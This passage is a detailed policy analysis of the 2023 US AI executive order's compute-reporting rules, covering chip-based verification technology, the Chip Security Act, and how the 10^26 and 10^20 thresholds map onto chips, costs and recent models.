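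### Whether reporting was meant to stand alone

In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues reviewed this work alongside the chip-based proposals. They explained why both concentrate on compute when AI also depends on data and algorithms. Anyone can copy data, algorithms or a trained model, but chips are physical objects, and large clusters are detectable by their size and power use. Compute is excludable, meaning an owner or a government can deny someone the use of a chip. It is also quantifiable, because people can count chips and operations. Finally, a few companies dominate several steps in making the chips, so governments have only a few firms to deal with.

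Sastry and colleagues list four ways to make AI development more visible to governments: estimates from public information, compulsory reports by developers and cloud providers, an international chip registry, and workload monitoring that protects privacy. The 19 authors disagreed about which of their proposals, if any, were desirable.

They also write that computing power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified". This is reasonable for a cluster's capacity, since an inspector can count the chips, but too optimistic for a training run. There was still no standard way to count a run's operations and no proven way to authenticate a training record.

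Self-reporting therefore had its own purposes, besides being a weaker form of chip-based verification. Researchers were working on accounts of training compute three years before Shavit published his plan. Reports could help officials identify which companies were building the most advanced models and decide whom to regulate, and could give the government experience with the technology. Much of that benefit would remain even if some reports were inaccurate, as long as most companies were honest.

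Many of these researchers, however, saw reports as a first step. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* describes compute accounting as insufficient on its own but a possible basis for audits. Egan and Heim mention "proof of training" as a way customers could in future confirm how they had used their compute. After the order, Heim and colleagues wrote that its requirements for developers would eventually need verification to be effective. A later proposal, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), would have regulators inspect cloud providers' customer records, usage logs and system settings.

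The two lines of research also involved some of the same people. Heim and Fist had helped design the chip register for export controls, and both worked on *Governing Through the Cloud*. Egan and Heim contributed to that paper and to the study by Sastry and colleagues. Agreement among these papers is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among separate groups would be.

Judging by their own words, the authors eventually wanted verification, but it did not have to come from the chips. Audits, site visits, whistleblower protection and comparisons with cloud records were all possible with 2023 technology. Of these, section 4.2 included only the cloud reports, and only for foreign customers, so the immaturity of chip-based methods cannot fully explain why the order had no means of checking what developers said. A lack of legal authority may have been a larger obstacle. Heim and colleagues thought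 that the Defense Production Act did not provide for continuous verification and that the government would probably need new legislation, although section 705 of the Act does mention inspections.

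## Prototypes and tests: how ready chip-based verification was

In October 2023, some data-centre chips could prove to a remote computer which firmware they were running, but no chip on sale could prove how much computation had gone into a model. The order therefore could not have required developers to support their reports with chip records. Section 4.2 did not call for work on the missing technology, though it could have.

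### What chips could already do

Chipmakers protect firmware with digital signatures. Before a chip starts, it checks that the manufacturer signed its firmware, and it refuses to run an altered version. Engineers call this secure boot. A related feature, remote attestation, lets an outsider confirm which firmware a chip is running:

1. The chip holds a private key that its owner cannot read.
2. The chip calculates a hash of its firmware and signs the hash with that key.
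3. The outsider checks the signature with the matching public key and compares the hash with that of the approved version.

On-chip security features were already common. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), published ten weeks after the order, gives several examples. Apple uses on-chip security to keep unauthorised apps off the iPhone, and Google uses it to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Many online games use a security chip in the player's computer to prevent cheating.

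Nvidia's H100 also had counters for floating-point operations, memory use, power and traffic between chips. Ansari reports that researchers at RAND thought chipmakers could adapt these counters to enforce a limit on computation. But Nvidia built them for debugging software, and firmware can access them. Ansari considers them the weakest of the proposed ways to measure computation when the chip's owner is dishonest.

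The H100 supports confidential computing on only one chip at a time, using dedicated circuits that encrypt the chip's traffic with the rest of the computer, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). Protecting a job spread over several chips would probably require similar circuits on the fast links between them. A run of 10^26 operations needs thousands of H100s constantly exchanging data, so the protected mode did not work for the runs that the order covered. Many older chips had even less protection, and *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* warned that many of the hundreds of thousands already sold might be impossible to upgrade.

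Methods for proving how a developer had trained a model were less developed. Nobody had built Shavit's snapshot firmware or solved the problem of authenticating training records. Requiring signed firmware would have been feasible for newer chips, but the signature would have shown only that a chip was running approved software, not what its owner had computed with it.

### The assessments of January 2024

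CNAS and RAND both published assessments of chip-based methods in January 2024. CNAS was more optimistic about existing technology. It found that AI chips already had many of the necessary features and that chipmakers could probably fill the gaps with moderate effort. The main difficulty was physical security. Commercial security features are not usually designed to resist a well-funded attacker who has physical access to the chip, and under a verification rule the attacker could be the chip's owner.

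CNAS estimated that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to make the hardware secure enough. Ansari cites another estimate from the same research, that it would then take four more years for enough of the world's chips to have the new features. If work had begun on the day Biden signed the order, the hardware would have been ready between April 2025 and October 2027, and widespread between 2029 and 2031. Developers had to start reporting by 28 January 2024, and the government rescinded the order in January 2025, three months before the earliest date the hardware could have been ready.

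The estimate comes from researchers who wanted governments to adopt the technology, and no chipmaker had tested the estimate by building such a chip. Ansari's paper, written two years later, repeats it without independent confirmation.

The amount of protection needed also depends on who might cheat. CNAS distinguished three settings:

- **Minimally adversarial:** attackers spend little and badly want to avoid discovery.
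- **Covertly adversarial:** attackers spend heavily but still want to avoid discovery.
- **Openly adversarial:** attackers spend very heavily and do not care who finds out.

An American developer reporting to its own government probably belongs in one of the first two groups, since it has staff, investors and property within reach of US courts. For developers in those groups, chips might only need to be tamper-evident, meaning that any interference leaves permanent marks. CNAS called this a relatively feasible next step and thought it could be enough if inspectors occasionally examined the hardware. Verifying the order's reports might therefore have required less new technology than controlling chips sold abroad, but it would still have required inspections, which section 4.2 did not set up.

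CNAS's first recommendation was another executive order that would create a working group led by NIST to get these mechanisms into every data-centre AI chip under export controls. It also proposed giving chipmakers that added security features easier access to foreign markets, and offering a public prize for finding flaws in existing chips. In the short term, it suggested firmware updates that would tie some exported chips to the terms of their export licences. It did not recommend an immediate requirement for American developers.

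CNAS listed domestic reporting among the later uses. Secure chips could let developers report large training runs in a way the government could trust. They might also help with the order's lower threshold for biological models, because a method such as Choi and colleagues' could show which data a developer had used.

RAND, which in 2023 had described chip controls as a research moonshot, concentrated on ways to limit what a chip's owner could do. O'Gara and colleagues describe two designs from RAND's study. In a "fixed set", the manufacturer joins a group of chips into a pod. The chips exchange data quickly within the pod but slowly with anything outside it, which makes it difficult to combine many pods for a large training run. With "offline licensing", a chip needs a digital licence that allows a certain amount of computation. Once the chip has used that amount, it slows down or stops until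 the owner obtains another.

Licensing has a commercial precedent in Intel On Demand, which makes customers buy licences to unlock some processor features. A licence that limits computation also needs a reliable meter, which a government could use to check a developer's reported total. A fixed set would be less useful for checking reports because it restricts a cluster's size without recording what the cluster computes. Gabriel Kulp worked on both the RAND study and the 2025 paper, so the paper's favourable treatment of these designs is not an independent endorsement.

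### Designs for measuring computation

In August 2024, O'Gara, Kulp and other specialists in chip security, machine learning and policy met to discuss how such mechanisms might work. Their paper of May 2025 sets out a procedure for compute accounting. A protected meter on the chip records its activity, the chip signs the reading with its private key, and a regulator verifies the signature. By 2026, researchers had proposed three main ways to build the meter, which Ansari compares:

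| Design | How it works | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted counters | The chipmaker adds a licensed limit to counters that chips like the H100 already have | Cheapest, because most of the hardware exists | Firmware can reach the counters |
| Guarantee processor | A second processor in a sealed enclosure monitors all instructions and data going to and from the AI chip | Engineers have one boundary to protect | A single successful attack defeats it, and its effect on speed is unknown |
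| Embedded security blocks | Thousands of small circuits across the chip each check for a valid licence | An attacker has to defeat many circuits | The circuits are physically exposed across the chip |

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed the guarantee processor, and *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposed the embedded blocks. Each block would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an H100. Space on the chip is therefore unlikely to be the obstacle.

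All three are still designs. In April 2026, Ansari rated on-chip metering as technically plausible but lacking a working prototype. He worked from published research and chose the more cautious rating when sources disagreed, so he would have missed a prototype that a chipmaker had kept secret. But a government could not have relied on a meter that nobody outside one company had tested.

Petrie favours a meter that counts clock cycles, the regular ticks that time a chip's work, because they are easy to track and relatively hard to falsify. But cycles also pass while the chip's arithmetic units wait for data, so the count gives only an upper limit on computation, as a cloud provider's bill for chip-hours does. The meter's signed count would be more trustworthy than a bill but no more precise. Counting the arithmetic itself would give a more exact figure.

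The totals from individual chips also would not show how much of the work went into one model. The regulator would need to know which chips had worked together, and whether they were training a model, running a finished one or doing something else. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting all traffic between chips and controlling who receives the keys, so that each chip could exchange data only with an approved set of chips. The scheme would have to allow for repairs, because owners of large clusters regularly replace failed chips.

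Tamper sensors are also harder to use at scale. If each chip's sensor gave a false alarm once every ten years on average, a cluster of 38,000 H100s would have about ten false alarms a day. If each alarm shut down a chip, the alarms would repeatedly interrupt the training run. This is one reason a successful test on a single chip would not show that a mechanism was ready for a large cluster.

### Checking where a chip is

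Engineers have made more progress on verifying a chip's location. The usual method measures how long the chip takes to answer a message:

1. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, called a challenge.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures the delay.
4. Other servers repeat the test, and a computer combines their results to estimate the chip's position.

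The speed of light limits how far a chip can be from a server if it replies within a given time. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal can have covered at most 2,000 kilometres round trip, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of Singapore. Even at the faster speed of light in empty space, the limit would be 1,500 kilometres. Mainland China is more than 2,000 kilometres away, so the chip cannot be there. The same delay measured from Hanoi would not rule out China, because Hanoi is close to the Chinese border.

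Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, reports that engineers have demonstrated delay-based checks on H100s. This is good evidence that the basic method works on a chip that was available when Biden signed the order, but weaker evidence that it would work everywhere. O'Gara and colleagues list accuracy near borders and use on millions of chips among the open questions. The method also depends on keeping each chip's private key secret from its owner.

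In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. It could indicate which country a chip is in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

### The Chip Security Act

US lawmakers have tried to require location checks for exported chips. In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, and eight members from both parties introduced a version in the House, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). One of the eight, Bill Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, told Reuters that much of the technology was already in Nvidia's products. Independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed.

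In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, publicly called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them. Newsroom America, relaying his interview with MIT Technology Review, notes that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for confirmation. Foster cosponsors the bill and the association opposed it, so both had reason to present the evidence selectively. The demonstration on H100s supports Foster, at least on whether the method can work.

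The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips. That term includes periodic visits by auditors as well as hardware, firmware and software, so Commerce could require visits alone, without any new technology. Rehman argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, since an owner who knew the date could prepare for them.

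By December 2026, the bill was close to becoming law. Congressional leaders had agreed to include it and two other export-control bills in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled his support, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), Scott's approval was the last one needed, and the text of the package was due within days.

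Even if it passes, the Chip Security Act will do little to verify the kind of report that section 4.2 required. It covers chips that companies send abroad or transfer within foreign countries, while the developers the order covered mostly trained their models in the United States. It also concerns only a chip's location, so a check could confirm that an H100 was in a data centre in Virginia but not whether it had spent the last three months training a model or running weather forecasts.

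Location checks would help with one part of Shavit's scheme, the directory of chips, because inspectors could find missing chips without visiting each one. These checks need the same protected keys and signed messages as a compute meter, but they would not produce weight snapshots or authentic training records. Developers are learning to spread training over several distant clusters. O'Gara and colleagues expect this to make measuring a run much harder but to affect location checks less.

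Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. Chipmakers would have to build a reliable meter if those licences limited the amount of computation, as in RAND's design, but not if they only identified an approved owner.

### Why measurement was still not ready

The order may have left out verification because the technology was not ready. Even CNAS's most optimistic estimate of how long the technology would take was far longer than the 90 days developers had before their reports were due. Proving that training records were authentic was also an unsolved research problem, and a government deadline could not guarantee a solution. A requirement to use chip-based verification in early 2024 would have failed.

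The technology may also have remained unready because nobody required or paid for it. CNAS's estimate assumed a serious effort by the leading chip firms. In December 2024, CNAS (2024) was still asking the government to fund research and give chipmakers commercial reasons to do their own. In April 2026, 27 months after the estimate, Ansari found no working prototype of an on-chip meter. This could mean that chipmakers never started, or that they tried in private and found the problem harder than CNAS expected.

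Location checks offer a rough comparison. Lawmakers proposed requiring them in May 2025, and Nvidia announced a tool that could help with them seven months later. Lawmakers proposed no similar requirement for a compute meter, and no such meter appeared. This is only weak evidence for the second explanation, because Nvidia may have developed its tool for customers who wanted to monitor performance, and locating one chip is much easier than proving what thousands of chips computed together.

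The lack of a requirement probably explains more of the delay in secure counters and tamper-evident hardware, which mainly needed engineering, than of the delay in authenticating training records, for which researchers still lacked a method. The order could have funded or organised both kinds of work without making any developer depend on the results.

On 25 October 2023, five days before Biden signed the order, the Commerce Department published new export controls on AI chips, along with a request for comment that CNAS took as a sign of official interest in on-chip governance. So at least some officials in the department that would handle the order's reports were already considering chip-based controls, though for exports and not for checking what American developers reported.

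## Measurements: what the thresholds of 10^26 and 10^20 meant

Without trustworthy records from the chips, anyone who wanted to know a model's training compute had to calculate it. Biden set the order's thresholds in these calculated quantities, so which models and clusters the order covered depended on how people did the calculations.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

Someone who knows a model's design can estimate the number of operations used to train it by multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens (words and word fragments) in the training data. For each token, every parameter takes part in about six operations: one multiplication and one addition when the computer runs the data through the model, and about four more when it works out how to adjust the parameters.

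Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.8 × 10^25 operations

Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that keeps a public database of AI models, gives the same total. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should count only the parameters used. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion for each token, so multiplying by the full number would give a total nearly eleven times too high.

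The other method is the hardware calculation: chips times running time times top speed times utilisation, the engineers' term for the fraction of top speed that chips reach in practice. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. Taking 95 days, or 8.2 million seconds, and the A100's top speed of 3.12 × 10^14 operations per second:

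25,000 × (8.2 × 10^6) × (3.12 × 10^14) = 6.4 × 10^25 operations at top speed

Epoch AI, also working from hardware and training time, estimates 2.1 × 10^25, which implies a utilisation of about 33 per cent. At 40 per cent, the total would be 2.6 × 10^25. Outsiders usually know least about utilisation, but it rarely changes a result by more than a factor of two.

Lennart Heim noted in *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (April 2024) that fewer developers were publishing their compute totals, probably for competitive reasons. When a developer discloses neither the design nor the hardware, Epoch AI estimates a model's compute from its test scores. It fits a curve to the scores and compute of models with known totals, then reads off the compute that matches the new model's scores. In trials on models with known totals, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 per cent range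 of 1.1 to 5. The method can distinguish a model at 10^24 from one at 10^26, but it cannot establish whether a model estimated at 7 × 10^25 is above the 10^26 threshold.

### Where 10^26 stood in 2023

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training used about a fifth of the order's main threshold of 10^26 operations. The start-up Inflection said that Inflection-2, which it announced in November 2023, used a tenth. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, announced five weeks after the order, used about half, but that estimate relies partly on test scores. If it is too low by a factor of two, Gemini reached the threshold. As of April 2024, Heim knew of no public model that had reached it. On the cluster that trained GPT-4, a run of 10^26 operations would have taken about 450 days.

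In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Jack Clark calculated what runs of this size would cost at March 2024 prices. Clark co-founded the AI company Anthropic and had earlier worked with Whittlestone on their proposal for government monitoring.

| | 10^26 on H100s | 10^26 on A100s | 10^25 on H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the numbers | 8-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit |
| Utilisation | 40% | 60% | 40% |
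| Chip-hours | 34.7 million | 148 million | 3.5 million |
| Price per chip-hour | $2 | $0.80 | $2 |
| Total | $69 million | $119 million | $7 million |

Clark added 50% for bugs and hardware problems, which brought his estimate for a 10^26 run on H100s to $104 million. The same run would cost about $139 million before the extra 50% if it used 16-bit numbers, which an H100 handles at half the speed. These totals leave out staff and experiments. Clark thought very few companies had spent $100 million on a single run, but many had spent more than $10 million. He therefore expected the European Union's threshold of 10^25 to cover more companies than its drafters had planned for.

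The Federal Register text doesn't explain the choice of 10^26 or 10^23, and nobody in the Biden administration appears to have published a reason for either. Scharre reported that officials said they wanted to cover future models and not existing ones. That explains why the main threshold had to be higher than GPT-4's training compute, but not why they chose 10^26 over 5 × 10^25 or 3 × 10^26. Convenience may have played a part, since 10^26 was the first power of ten above the training compute of every known model.

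Heim interprets the 10^26 threshold as a judgement that no model of the time was dangerous enough to worry about, even after improvements such as fine-tuning and better prompting. He estimates that such improvements can raise performance by as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute would. An improved GPT-4 might then match an unimproved model trained with 1 × 10^26 to 4 × 10^26 operations. On this reading, the administration was prepared to leave even that improved version unreported. Heim's interpretation draws on discussions with governments and others, but it is still an outsider's inference.

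The threshold for biological models, 10^23 operations, is harder to explain. At Clark's rates, that much computation would cost about $69,000, and 100 H100s could perform it in two weeks, so a university laboratory could cross the threshold. Heim suggests that the largest biological models were only at about 10^23 at the time, and one appeared to have passed it by April 2024. The administration thus set the biological threshold roughly level with the largest biological models, although it set the main threshold above every existing model.

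Heim also points out that a developer could escape the lower threshold by adding enough ordinary text to the training data, because it applies to models trained "primarily" on biological sequences. He suggests covering any model that uses that much compute to train with biological data, whatever else the data contains. Even then, a single number might not suit every kind of biological model, because a model that predicts how viruses escape immunity may be dangerous at a smaller scale than one that predicts what a protein does.

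### From operations per second to chips and days

An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so a cluster at the order's threshold of 10^20 would have about 100,000 of them. At top speed, the cluster would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or 11.6 days. At 40 per cent utilisation, it would take 29 days.

A cluster at the 10^20 threshold takes the same time to perform 10^26 operations with any type of chip, because the time depends only on the two thresholds. Faster chips would reduce the number of machines in the cluster but would not shorten the run. At 40 per cent utilisation, therefore, any run of 10^26 operations lasting more than 29 days can fit on a cluster too small to report. Leading developers train for longer than that, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.

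Suppose a company has 40,000 H100s in one data centre:

1. Their combined top speed is 40,000 × 10^15 = 4 × 10^19 operations per second, which is 40 per cent of the cluster threshold.
2. At 40 per cent utilisation, they perform 1.6 × 10^19 operations per second.
3. They reach 10^26 operations in 6.25 million seconds, or about 72 days.

The company would have to report the training run but not the cluster. If it failed to report the run, the government would have no cluster report to give it grounds for suspicion. A foreign developer could also rent the same 40,000 chips without being reported, because of the gap Fist noticed in the cloud rule.

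The example assumes that every chip works on the same run without long interruptions and that the company trains with 16-bit numbers. The order doesn't specify how many bits the numbers should have or which of a chip's advertised speeds to use. As Clark notes, Nvidia's data sheet lists an 8-bit speed for the H100 of nearly 4 × 10^15 operations per second, but that figure relies on sparsity, a feature that saves work by skipping some of the numbers. Sparsity generally doesn't help in training, so the relevant 8-bit speed is about half the listed speed.

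| Speed counted for one H100 | H100s needed to reach the cluster threshold | Would 40,000 H100s be reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit: 1 × 10^15 | 100,000 | No |
| 8-bit: 2 × 10^15 | 50,000 | No |
| 8-bit with sparsity: 4 × 10^15 | 25,000 | Yes |

With 8-bit numbers and the same utilisation, the 40,000 chips would finish in 36 days and still be below the cluster threshold. The 8-bit speed also explains the estimate, used in late 2023, that about 50,000 chips would reach that threshold. The order's wording, a "theoretical maximum" capacity "for training AI", seems to favour using the 8-bit speed. Still, a company with 60,000 H100s could have argued that its cluster was exempt because it trained only with 16-bit numbers.

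The order also counted only machines in a single data centre. At 16-bit precision, a company could put 60,000 H100s in each of two data centres without having to report either. It could still train one model across both, though less efficiently.

A cluster threshold of 3 × 10^19 operations per second would have closed most of the gap, because a run of 10^26 operations on a cluster below that threshold would take more than 95 days at 40 per cent utilisation. It would also have brought in reports from more companies that never trained such a model. Cluster reports would have been a weak check in any case. Companies also use their chips to experiment and to run finished models, so a company that reported a large cluster but no large training run would often have been telling the truth. *Transformer* cites an estimate that running finished models takes 44 per cent of OpenAI's computing power.

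The largest data centres have since grown well past the 10^20 threshold. According to Epoch AI, the largest known data centre in 2026, which Amazon and Anthropic use in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, it could perform 10^26 operations in about four days.

### The dispute over compute as a measure of risk

In September 2024, ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* set out the main objections to the order's threshold and to a California bill that used the same number. The article describes 10^26 as operations per second, which would be a million times the order's cluster threshold. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if curing cancer took a model of that size. Sara Hooker, who led research at the AI company Cohere, found "no clear scientific support" for using compute as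 a proxy for risk. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, said the measure was proposed in good faith but was already becoming obsolete. Developers were doing more with smaller models, and a widely used small model could do more harm than a huge experimental one.

Horowitz's objection is easy to answer because the order required companies to report large models, not to stop training them. The developer of a model that might cure cancer would only have had to file some paperwork. Defenders of the threshold accept that it will cover some harmless models, because they intend it only as a filter to help officials decide where to look more closely. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for such rules, called it "sort of the best thing we have".

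Heim makes this case by comparing compute with other measures. He rates a model's tested abilities as a better guide to risk than compute, but thorough tests are expensive, a developer can train a model to do badly on simple ones, and nobody can test a model before it exists. Parameters are easy to count, but a huge model with random weights is harmless. Compute is cheap to measure, available before training, and hard to reduce without making the model worse. He compares the threshold to vehicle rules that apply above 3.5 tonnes, which are also crude.

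Better algorithms are a more serious problem, because they let developers train capable models while staying below the threshold. Heim co-wrote a law journal article defending thresholds, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, which cites research finding that algorithmic improvements have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. If that pace held from October 2023, then by December 2026 a developer could match a 2023 model trained with 10^26 operations by using about 6 × 10^24, which is below even the European threshold.

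Epoch AI's data suggest that something like this has happened. Its capabilities index combines many tests into one score. The table compares scores and compute estimates that Epoch AI listed in August 2026.

| Model | Release | Estimated training compute | Index score (uncertainty range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 (145–154) |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 (147–156) |
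| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 (145–155) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | 150 (147–157) |

GPT-5 appeared a month after Grok 4 and scored at least as well with roughly an eighth of the compute. If the order had still been in force, xAI would have had to report Grok 4, but OpenAI would not have had to report GPT-5. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released nine months later, used about a fiftieth of Grok 4's compute. Epoch AI labels its figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, and the score ranges overlap, so the ranking is uncertain. But the gaps in compute are too large to be explained by ordinary estimation errors.

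A regulator could lower the threshold as algorithms improve. In Heim's view, the threshold should fall no faster than algorithms improve, and it could stay where it is or even rise if society learns to cope with models of a given ability. He also considered "effective compute", which adjusts the raw total for better algorithms. He rejected it for regulation because researchers have no agreed way to measure it, regulators could calculate it only after training, and the figures would reveal a company's technical progress to its rivals.

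The filter defence therefore works better against the complaint that the threshold covers harmless models than against the complaint that it misses dangerous ones, because officials can quickly clear a harmless model once it is reported but may never examine a dangerous one that nobody had to report. The risk of missing a dangerous model was small for a few years, when the most capable models were usually also among the largest, but by 2025 that was no longer reliably the case.

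### Models above 10^26

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists xAI's Grok-3 as the first model estimated to exceed 10^26. Epoch AI estimates Grok-3's training compute at 4.6 × 10^26. xAI released the model in February 2025, the month after President Trump rescinded the order. But the order also covered planned and ongoing training, so xAI may still have had to report the run while the order was in force.

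In May 2025, Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would be trained with more than 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. It warned that a fixed threshold would soon leave regulators with many models to deal with. Outsiders cannot count how many models exceed the threshold now, because developers rarely disclose how much compute they use. In August 2026, Epoch AI had no compute estimate for most of the year's leading models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5. In September, it still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, as the largest known training run.

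Some of the existing estimates also conflict. In mid-2025, Epoch AI estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10^25 operations. It later put GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10^25, but its *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argued that GPT-4.5 had very likely used more than GPT-5. If so, at least one of the two numbers is wrong. Epoch AI also gave a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, but its August 2026 table has no figure for that model.

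On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that had advanced the state of the art. He said that people had generally overestimated Anthropic's training compute and that many recent gains had come from better algorithms. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) also reported that Anthropic had been proposing a threshold of 10^25 for large developers since June.

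McCandlish expects a lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, which makes his support for it more credible. But the disclosure also makes Anthropic look efficient, and outsiders can't check it. It also leaves out the exceptions. In a LessWrong reply to backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" means Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10^26 operations.

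Four days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had criticised the proposed 10^25 threshold as a burden on smaller developers. He put the leading models at roughly 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He and McCandlish could both be right if they had different models in mind, but the public record is not enough to tell.

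### Reinforcement learning and computing at the time of use

McCandlish's figure includes reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training adjusts its weights to favour successful attempts. Developers do this after pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw data. In early 2024, reinforcement learning was part of fine-tuning, which added about 1 per cent to pre-training compute, or 10 per cent in the largest case Heim knew of. He recommended counting only pre-training, partly because customers repeatedly fine-tune the same model, and each new version might otherwise need its own report.

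That changed from about September 2024, when developers began using reinforcement learning to train "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI gives the example of a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on later training, and could now get the same performance with $20 million and $2 million. Developers then increased the compute used for later training, by one estimate tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1 per cent of pre-training compute to an equal amount in eight months.

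What counts as training compute can now decide whether a developer has to report a model. If a company uses 6 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and the same amount for reinforcement learning, the total of 1.2 × 10^26 is above the order's threshold, but pre-training alone is well below it. The order did not specify which stages to count. The EU's AI Act counts both, along with any compute used to generate synthetic training data. That data may come from a much larger model than the one being trained, and Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should then include the compute used to train the larger one.

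Epoch AI also finds it harder to estimate the training compute of reasoning models. These models use extra computing to answer each question, which raises their test scores, so Epoch AI does not use the scores to estimate their training compute. For OpenAI's o1 and o3, it says only that training compute probably exceeded 10^25 operations.

The computing done when a model is used may come to matter more than further training. Toby Ord of the University of Oxford compared the two using OpenAI's published test results. He found that matching the gain from 100 times more computing at use typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Such increases were practical when developers were starting from very little, but he expects that to end soon, after which most further gains from this approach would come from longer and more expensive answers. The order's 10^26 threshold did not count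 computing at use. Its cluster threshold would have covered a large enough data centre used only to answer questions, but the owner would not have had to report what the chips were doing.

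## Documents: the proposals of 2023 compared with the order

A threshold of 10^26 operations appeared in congressional testimony four months before Biden signed the order. Jason Matheny, the president of RAND, included it in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), his testimony to a House committee on 22 June. He had made similar proposals, with a different figure for training runs, to a Senate subcommittee on 19 April in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

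Two days before the April testimony, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI risk, published *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (2023). He also sat on Anthropic's board, without pay or shares. On 19 September, six weeks before the order, the RAND scientist Jeff Alstott gave another Senate subcommittee six recommendations in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023). Matheny and Alstott had both worked at the White House before they joined RAND.

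A memo titled *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security License Requirements* contains many of the same proposals, but it has no named author or date.

| Text | Computing clusters | Training runs | Cloud customers | Security and testing | Controls in chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muehlhauser, 17 April | Track advanced chips; license large clusters | License frontier models | No proposal | Strict security; an independent auditor does some of the testing | Required security features; means of emergency shutdown |
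| Matheny, 19 April | Report above 1,000 chips | Report above 10^27 bit operations | Checks on all customers, through Defense Department contracts | Security against theft, through the same contracts | A research "moon shot" |
| Matheny, 22 June | Report above 1,000 chips | Report above 10^26 operations | Checks on all customers, through federal contracts | Security through federal contracts; tests before release | A research moonshot |
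| Alstott, 19 September | Report and secure above 10,000 chips | Security duties and independent assessment above 10^26 operations | Checks on anyone running a very large computation | Both required; unsafe models could be held back | No proposal |
| The order, 30 October | Report above 10^20 operations per second | Report above 10^26 operations | Reports on foreign customers only | Report security measures and test results | None |
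| Unsigned memo, undated | License above 1,000 chips | License above 10^27 bit operations | Cluster owners report large runs | Both required for a licence | No proposal |

Muehlhauser gave no threshold for clusters or licences. His one example of a figure, for controls on exporting models, was the computing that $1 billion could buy. At the chip-rental prices Clark used in 2024, $1 billion would buy roughly 10^27 operations, about ten times the order's threshold.

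### The unsigned memo

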